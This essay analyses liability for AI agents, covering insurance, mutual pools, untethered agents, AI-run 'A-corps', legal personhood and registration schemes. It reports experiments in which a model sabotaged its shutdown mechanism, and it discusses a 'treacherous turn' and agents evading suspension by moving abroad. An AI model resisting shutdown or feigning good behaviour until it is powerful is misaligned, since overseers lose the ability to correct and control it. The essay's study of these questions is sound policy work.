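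Some insurers now cover AI explicitly. AIUC launched in 2025 with a combination of insurance and an auditable safety standard for agents (Fortune, 2025). Doctronic has malpractice cover for the software that renews prescriptions in Utah. But specialist policies are at an early stage and not widely available, according to Afroze, a researcher at the Center for AI and Digital Policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that policies explicitly cover some threats, exclude some and do not mention others, while some threats fall outside what private insurers normally handle. The paper relies on insurers' public statements, which may differ from their contracts.

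Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030, but only if they share data and agree on standards. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. The exclusion is prudent for the insurer, but it would leave the manufacturer without cover if a model update made its agent start passing bad seals.

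### Mutual pools

Insurers worry about such updates because three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose 100 manufacturers each have a 1% chance per year of a $500,000 loss, so their losses average $500,000 a year in total. If the losses are independent, the chance of five or more in the same year is about 0.3%, and a $2 million fund would nearly always cover them. If the manufacturers all use the same model, and it has a 1% chance per year of failing for everyone at once, the average is the same, but claims in a year when it fails come to $50 million.

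Afroze proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, inspired by the Protection and Indemnity Clubs that shipowners have run since 1855. Shipowners pay into a club at the start of the year, and if claims are higher than expected, the club can ask them for more. This makes it less important to price the risk correctly in advance, which is useful when nobody knows how often agents fail. Members also have a reason to keep careless companies out, since they would help pay those companies' claims.

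Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for the companies that develop the most advanced models, based partly on arrangements in the nuclear power industry. It would have few members to share a loss, but they would know far more about one another's risks than an outside insurer could. The proposal relies on governments for disasters costing more than the low tens of billions of dollars.

A mutual on its own doesn't protect its members against a fault they all share. If one bad update affects all 100 manufacturers, each has to pay the pool $500,000, which is what it would have lost without the pool. To spread the loss, the pool needs members that use different models, or an outside insurer to cover the largest claims.

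### Whether money is enough

Insurance can make people careless. A manufacturer with full cover for false inspection statements has less reason to repair a faulty gauge. Companies with unreliable agents are also the most eager to buy cover. Hu and Chen list both problems as open questions for their design, and note that providers can make them worse by changing a model or its instructions after the insurer has assessed it. The usual remedies are deductibles, exclusions, and premiums that rise after a claim.

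Insurance can also encourage precautions. A post by the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing, which protects neighbouring houses as well as the owner's. A single homeowner has too little reason to pay for it, but an insurer that covers the whole street gets most of the benefit. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire risks. An insurer that covered hundreds of manufacturers could similarly pay for a good test of inspection agents. But it would have to be able to check whether its customers take care, and checking costs more than excluding AI from coverage altogether.

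Insurers also have little data to set prices with. The actuary James Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that records of what agents did are thin, and that agents can behave differently even when given the same inputs. Trout and colleagues add that agents change so quickly that past claims soon become a poor guide. They propose that insurers rely on performance tests, much as cyber insurers can hire people to try to break into a customer's network. This could work if the tests resemble the work the agent will do. Claude Fable 5's rate of false reports was 4.6% in one test and 39% in another, so an insurer that used the wrong test could set its premium at about an eighth of what it needed.

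Some harm can't be repaired with money. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaks of private data, irreversible transfers and effects on the physical world from Recourse, because nobody can credibly limit or measure the loss in advance. They would require strict approval before an agent does anything of that kind. This standard would also exclude the inspection statement, since a false one could flood a building. Excluding it seems too strict for seals in a garden pump, but reasonable for seals in a hospital's water supply. If a flood killed someone, a payout couldn't undo the death, no matter who had signed the statement.

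A payout can also lead people to treat a prohibited act as one they may pay to commit. If a delayed shipment costs the manufacturer $5,000 a day and a false statement costs it $1,000, it might sign the false statement, pay, and regard the matter as closed. In an experiment published in 2000 by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they could buy, and the lateness continued after the centres dropped the fine.

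A larger payout helps only partly, because the manufacturer could still gain more than the payout by lying about a valuable enough shipment. A better safeguard is to have consequences beyond the payout. A contract could preserve the water company's right to sue for its full loss, and bar the manufacturer's agent from signing more statements after a false one until somebody has found the cause. Someone who knowingly signs a false statement may also have committed fraud, which liability insurance generally doesn't cover.

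## Agents bound in their own name, and agents with nobody behind them

Somebody has to arrange a bond or an insurance policy. Suppose a trader sets up an AI agent to buy pump seals on credit, check them and resell them. The trader pays for a year of computing in advance, gives the agent a digital wallet, and disappears. The agent keeps trading. It orders 2,000 seals for $40,000 and doesn't pay, and the supplier can't find anyone to pursue.

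The economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson of Harvard call an agent "untethered" if there is no practical way to trace its acts to a legally accountable person or institution. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. People may release an agent on purpose, or its creator may die. The operator may be in North Korea, beyond the reach of foreign courts, or may be a shell company with no money. A chain of sub-agents may grow too long to follow. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* also cites the pair's observation that thousands of hobbyists already run open-source bots on their own machines.

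These cases need different remedies. The supplier can identify and sue a shell company but won't collect anything. It can't find the missing trader, who may be rich. Cowen and Pearson consider whether untethered agents should have to hold capital of their own. Other scholars would go further and make the agent, or a legal entity it runs, the party that owes the money.

### Thin and thick identity

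In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein distinguish two problems. The first, thin identity, is tying an agent's act to a human, such as the trader. The second, thick identity, is identifying a lasting agent with coherent goals, so the supplier could tell whether the agent asking for credit today is the one that failed to pay last month.

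Arbel and colleagues think thin identity isn't enough, because even a careful human can't foresee everything an agent will decide. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law punishes the employee, whether or not it also holds Walmart liable. Walmart's managers may have had no warning, but the employee could have chosen not to commit the crime. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to act on AI agents directly for the same reason.

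The law can deter misbehaviour only if it penalises the right thing. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this won't deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to whatever Betty did. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

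Copying creates this problem on a large scale. Suppose the trader's agent makes 20 copies of itself, and one signs a false inspection statement. If all 20 pursue the success of the same business, deleting that copy barely hinders them. If each pursues only its own task, a penalty on the other 19 won't change what the guilty copy does.

Nobody knows which description fits current models. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend self-interest to their copies, but the models may simply have reacted to a more dramatic prompt.

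Merging agents is no easier to handle than splitting them. When two companies merge, the surviving company normally takes on the debts of both. No similar rule determines who the debtor is if an agent that owes $40,000 pools its memory with one that has a spotless record. An agent's model, instructions and memory may also be replaced one at a time, or the agent may consist of models from several companies that work together for ten minutes. In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue that much of the writing on language models relies on assumptions about their identity without a framework for counting them.

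### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues avoid the counting problem with the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It is a company that humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. For the trader's business, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The trader registers the A-corp, publicly discloses who owns it, and puts in some money.
2. The registry records the A-corp's unique number and public key, and a managing agent receives the private key.
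3. The manager gives its sub-agents delegation credentials, and one of them orders the seals. The supplier checks the order against the registry.
4. If the A-corp doesn't pay, the supplier sues it in its own name and a court can take its assets.

Any act signed with the A-corp's certificate counts as the A-corp's act. The A-corp can't escape a contract by blaming a disloyal sub-agent, because the law doesn't recognise sub-agents.

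The manager has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since any agent with broad permissions could spend the money on something else. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals, so the supplier wouldn't need to know whether it had dealt with one copy or 20.

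Reyes described in 2021 how several American states had changed their business laws to allow companies run entirely through computer code. Wyoming and Tennessee, for example, recognise organisations whose members govern them through software. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, still requires a corporation's directors to be human.

The certificate works better for contracts than for harm to strangers, because an agent has to identify itself to buy seals on credit but has no reason to do so when it breaks into a computer. Arbel and colleagues accept that a voluntary registry would fail in cases like the break-in, and also where both sides of a deal prefer secrecy. They would eventually require agents to register before taking significant public actions, require businesses to check agents' credentials, and perhaps make businesses that don't check share the liability.

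### Whether an agent with assets would respond to liability

The proposal assumes that an agent with something to lose will take care not to lose it. Arbel and colleagues argue that every goal requires resources. An agent that runs a warehouse needs stock, and any agent needs computing power to run. If breaking a contract means losing those resources, a competent agent will weigh that loss in its decisions, just as it weighs the drawbacks of slow hardware.

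Their evidence is mostly this argument, plus an online demonstration in which language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. Shi and colleagues' games also suggest that models follow payoffs when told to maximise them. But responding to a penalty stated in the prompt is easy. There is less reason to expect an agent to consider a lawsuit that might arrive next winter while it is checking 2,000 seals.

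The agent also needs a goal that lasts that long. An agent told to sell one batch by Friday has no use for the A-corp's money after Friday, so it has no reason to care what a court does with that money.

The size of the assets also matters. In the earlier example, inspecting a batch cost $600 and one false statement in ten was discovered. An A-corp with $4,000 can't lose more than that, so skipping the inspection would cost it $400 on average, less than the $600 inspection. With $10,000 at stake, the average cost rises to $1,000, and inspecting is the better choice. But if the water company loses $500,000, it would recover at most 2% of its loss. A-corps might therefore hold enough money to affect their agents' behaviour but far too little to compensate the people they harm.

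An A-corp with a profitable future stands to lose those profits as well as its bank balance, but its human owner can take the money out. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the agents' might withdraw all the assets and close the company. They suggest that a sensible owner would instead pay the agents a kind of salary, by letting them spend some of the A-corp's money on their own goals. That may happen where the agents earn a lot, but an owner who sees a large lawsuit coming would have a strong reason to withdraw the money first. Courts can sometimes reverse such transfers if they can find the owner.

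Competition wouldn't necessarily favour honest A-corps either. It removes the ones that lose money, and if nine out of ten false statements go undiscovered, an A-corp that skips inspections may outlast one that pays for them. The premise is most plausible for agents that have long-term businesses and substantial assets, and whose mistakes others can easily detect. The order for seals fits this description fairly well, because the supplier always notices when it hasn't been paid, but the inspection statement fits it badly.

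### Anthropomorphism, betrayal and wealth

One objection to penalising AI agents is that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain. Arbel and colleagues reply that they use words such as "want" only to describe behaviour. *E. coli* bacteria change direction when the nutrients around them change, and predicting this doesn't require deciding whether bacteria have desires. The reply addresses the worry about feelings, but it doesn't show that a particular model pursues the same goal consistently enough across tasks for a penalty to affect it.

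People who work on AI safety worry more about a "treacherous turn", where an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need to. An A-corp could help it get rich in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that it is better if courts can see those resources and confiscate them. A legal route to wealth also makes rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop a rebel. This is persuasive for agents that still depend on banks and courts, but confiscation can't do much about an agent that no longer does, which is the kind that safety researchers worry about.

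The last objection is that successful A-corps could own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and give the proceeds to people who lose their jobs. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries or limit their size.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari doubts that politics would remain so independent. According to La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei* (2026), Harari warned that legal personhood gives access to financial, economic and political systems, and that AI agents could make a company's decisions about lawsuits and donations as well as purchases. A legislature chooses which powers an A-corp has, so it could withhold the power to make political donations, but it would need to do so before A-corps had money to spend on persuading it not to.

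### Contract rights as a way to avoid conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) had already made a more ambitious case for giving AI systems rights. They consider future systems that match human abilities and pursue goals humans don't share. They argue that existing law would leave humans and such systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, though both would be better off at peace.

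Some invented payoffs show how this works, with higher numbers being better.

| What the two sides do | Payoffs without trade | Payoffs with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 5 each |
| Only one attacks | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim | 4 for the attacker, 0 for the victim |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whether the other side stays peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). Salib and Goldstein would change this by giving AI systems the basic private-law rights that corporations have, including rights to own property and make contracts. If an AI can't enforce a contract, people can take its work and refuse to pay, so it has little reason to bargain. With enforceable contracts, both sides can gain from trade for years. In the table, this makes lasting peace worth 5, more than the 4 from a surprise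 attack.

Both sides can still get stuck attacking each other, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. And if one side becomes so strong that a successful attack is worth 10, an extra 2 from trade won't stop it from attacking. The argument therefore works best while neither side can win easily.

These rights also differ from those in the A-corp proposal. An AI that trades to pursue its own goals needs to keep some of the profit, but an A-corp's profits belong to its human owners. Neither set of rights is needed for the pump-seal supplier to get paid, because it can already sue the manufacturer.

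### Shielding the people behind the agent

In a 2017 paper, *Of, for, and by the People*, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed legal personhood for purely artificial systems. They warned that people could use such a system to avoid liability, by making it owe the debts while they keep the benefits. A court could order the system to pay, but the system might own nothing.

A similar case arose in the 1980s, when governments from many countries supported the price of tin through the International Tin Council, a legal person separate from its members. The council ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal traders. The creditors sued the governments, but Britain's highest court held in 1989 that only the council owed the debts. The governments later paid part of the money in a settlement.

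A pump manufacturer could do something similar by moving its inspection agent into an A-corp with $10,000 in the bank. If a false statement then costs the water company $500,000, the manufacturer would say the A-corp signed it. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, partly to encourage owners to register. The owner would therefore normally lose only what it had put in. They rely on courts to reach the owner's other assets when an A-corp has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and would accept wider liability if it proves necessary.

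The manufacturer can already attempt this with an ordinary subsidiary, so the danger isn't unique to AI. The A-corp would make it cheaper, because the manufacturer wouldn't need human managers and could have a separate A-corp for every batch. Registration fees would discourage this a little, and a minimum capital requirement that rises with the possible damage would discourage it more.

The shielding argument is much weaker when the operator has vanished. The supplier already has no usable claim against the trader, so giving it a claim against the agent's assets leaves it no worse off. It is hard to write a law that helps in this case without encouraging more traders to vanish.

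### Electronic persons, bans and Argentina's bill

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to consider a long-term legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter the following year. An expert group advising the Commission on liability concluded in 2019 that giving autonomous systems legal personality was unnecessary. The Parliament reversed its position in October 2020, when it recommended that new liability rules start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems, and doesn't create electronic persons.

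Some American states have barred AI from legal personhood. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, denying personhood to AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 and added land, weather and plants. Legislators in both states feared that granting personhood to nonhumans would dilute human rights. Ohio's House Bill 469 would provide that "[n]o AI system shall be granted the status of person", as quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026).

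The legislators' reason is hard to reconcile with the fact that corporations have been legal persons for centuries. These laws may also have less effect than they appear to, because an A-corp would give legal status to a company, not to the software running it. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* objects that without personhood it could be difficult to hold anyone liable when an autonomous agent causes harm and no human was clearly at fault. A ban makes that problem worse only if an AI with legal personhood would have had assets to pay damages.

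In June 2026 Argentina's President Javier Milei proposed "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots, in which human shareholders would be "permitted but not required", according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. An A-corp, in contrast, must have identifiable human owners. Milei argued that AI systems making independent judgments in unpredictable conditions can't exist without limited liability. Harari objected that an AI agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei's office replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026) that Harari's own book *Sapiens* praises limited liability companies as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions.

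Harari is right about an agent that owns nothing, but a company run by AI can have money to lose. Limited liability companies have also always had people who could go to prison. The draft law seems to recognise this. The Next Web (2026) reported that even the supposedly autonomous company would need a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported that experts warned in late September, when the law was still a bill, that it could turn the country into a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

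### A human at the end of the chain

Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center argues in a 2026 paper, described in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding agents to account. The paper starts with the history of nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. In India, for example, a Hindu idol can own land, but a human manager looks after the property and goes to court for it. An AI agent, by contrast, can act by itself but may have no human in the responsible role.

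Rajagopalan sorts agents by who develops and deploys them. Sometimes one firm builds and deploys the agent, as when a retailer uses its own purchasing software. Sometimes the developer and the deployer are separate but known, as when the pump manufacturer uses a provider's agent. Sometimes nobody can identify either one, as with an agent that the missing trader built from an anonymous open-source model.

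The paper tests each kind of deployment against five legal doctrines, and all five fail when nobody is identifiable. Agency law requires a principal, product liability a maker or seller, enterprise liability a business, and negligence a careless person. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the supplier still has to sue somebody. Making the agent a legal person would give the supplier a defendant to name, but there would be no representative to answer the lawsuit, no assets, and no way to stop the agent.

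Rajagopalan's alternative has six layers, drawn from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies. Existing rules like these show what each layer could do for the trader's agent.

| Layer | A rule of this kind | How it could apply to the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Owners register aircraft with a national authority | The trader registers before the agent can trade |
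| Identification | Drones broadcast an identifying signal in flight | The agent sends its number with every order |
| Verification | Inspectors check a truck's papers at the roadside | The supplier checks the number against the register |
| Financial responsibility | American trucking companies must carry liability cover | The trader posts a bond for unpaid orders |
| Lifecycle traceability | A ship keeps its identification number when its name or owner changes | The register records every change of model or operator |
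| Suspension | California suspended Cruise's driverless car permits in 2023 | The register marks the agent as suspended, and suppliers refuse its orders |

The layers support one another. A bond doesn't help a supplier that can't tell which agent it covers, and suspending an agent doesn't help if it can register again under a new name.

An agent would be harder to suspend than a vehicle, though. An aircraft has to land somewhere, and the authorities can then ground it, but an agent can move to a computer in another country within minutes. To enforce a suspension, the authorities would mostly have to rely on the businesses the agent needs, such as banks, suppliers and companies that rent out computing power, and some of them would trade with it anyway.

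Kevin Werbach's proposal in *Agents, Inc* falls between Rajagopalan's scheme and the A-corp. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that Werbach's basic registration would give an agent only a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, its responsible deployer, its access to data and how independently it acts. In return, deployers would get legal protections. According to *Agents, Inc*, these include limited liability, which courts could set aside in cases of abuse.

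Gervais and Nay think that attributing an agent's acts to people through agency law already achieves the practical results that supporters want from personhood. That is largely true when somebody knows who the principal is, but it doesn't help the supplier dealing with the trader's agent.

### Collecting from the missing trader

Suppose the agent's wallet holds $12,000. If an exchange holds the money, a court may be able to order the exchange to freeze it, whatever legal status the agent has. If only the agent has the key, the court has nobody to give an order to. Under existing law, the supplier's claim for $40,000 is probably against the trader, or the trader's estate if the trader has died.

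The results would differ if the trader had registered under either scheme, assuming for the second that the law required a $25,000 bond.

| | A-corp | Rajagopalan's six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the supplier pursues | The A-corp, in its own name | The registered person, and whoever issued the bond |
| Money available at once | $12,000, if a court can reach it | $25,000 |
| Who owes the rest | The A-corp, unless a court holds the owner liable | The trader |
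| What happens to the agent | It can keep trading while it can pay its debts | The authority can suspend it until somebody takes responsibility |

The second scheme looks better on these figures because of its bond, but the law could require A-corps to post one too. Both schemes use public registration, verified credentials and a named human, so a country could combine most of their features.

The choice matters more when the trader has died and the agent is profitable and honest. An A-corp could keep filling orders while the heirs inherited it, as they would a family company. Rajagopalan's approach would suspend the agent, interrupting deliveries to every customer until someone took over. Suspension is probably the better result if the agent also certifies seals, because nobody would be watching for a faulty gauge.

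If the trader never registered, neither scheme can recover the $40,000 afterwards. The supplier has to protect itself before shipping, and the simplest way is to demand payment in advance. Once the money has arrived, the supplier has little need to know who is behind the agent, except for legal checks such as those for sanctions or stolen funds.

The water company can't solve its problem that way. Unless it has good independent evidence that the unregistered agent is accurate, it should test the seals itself or buy its pumps from someone it can find.
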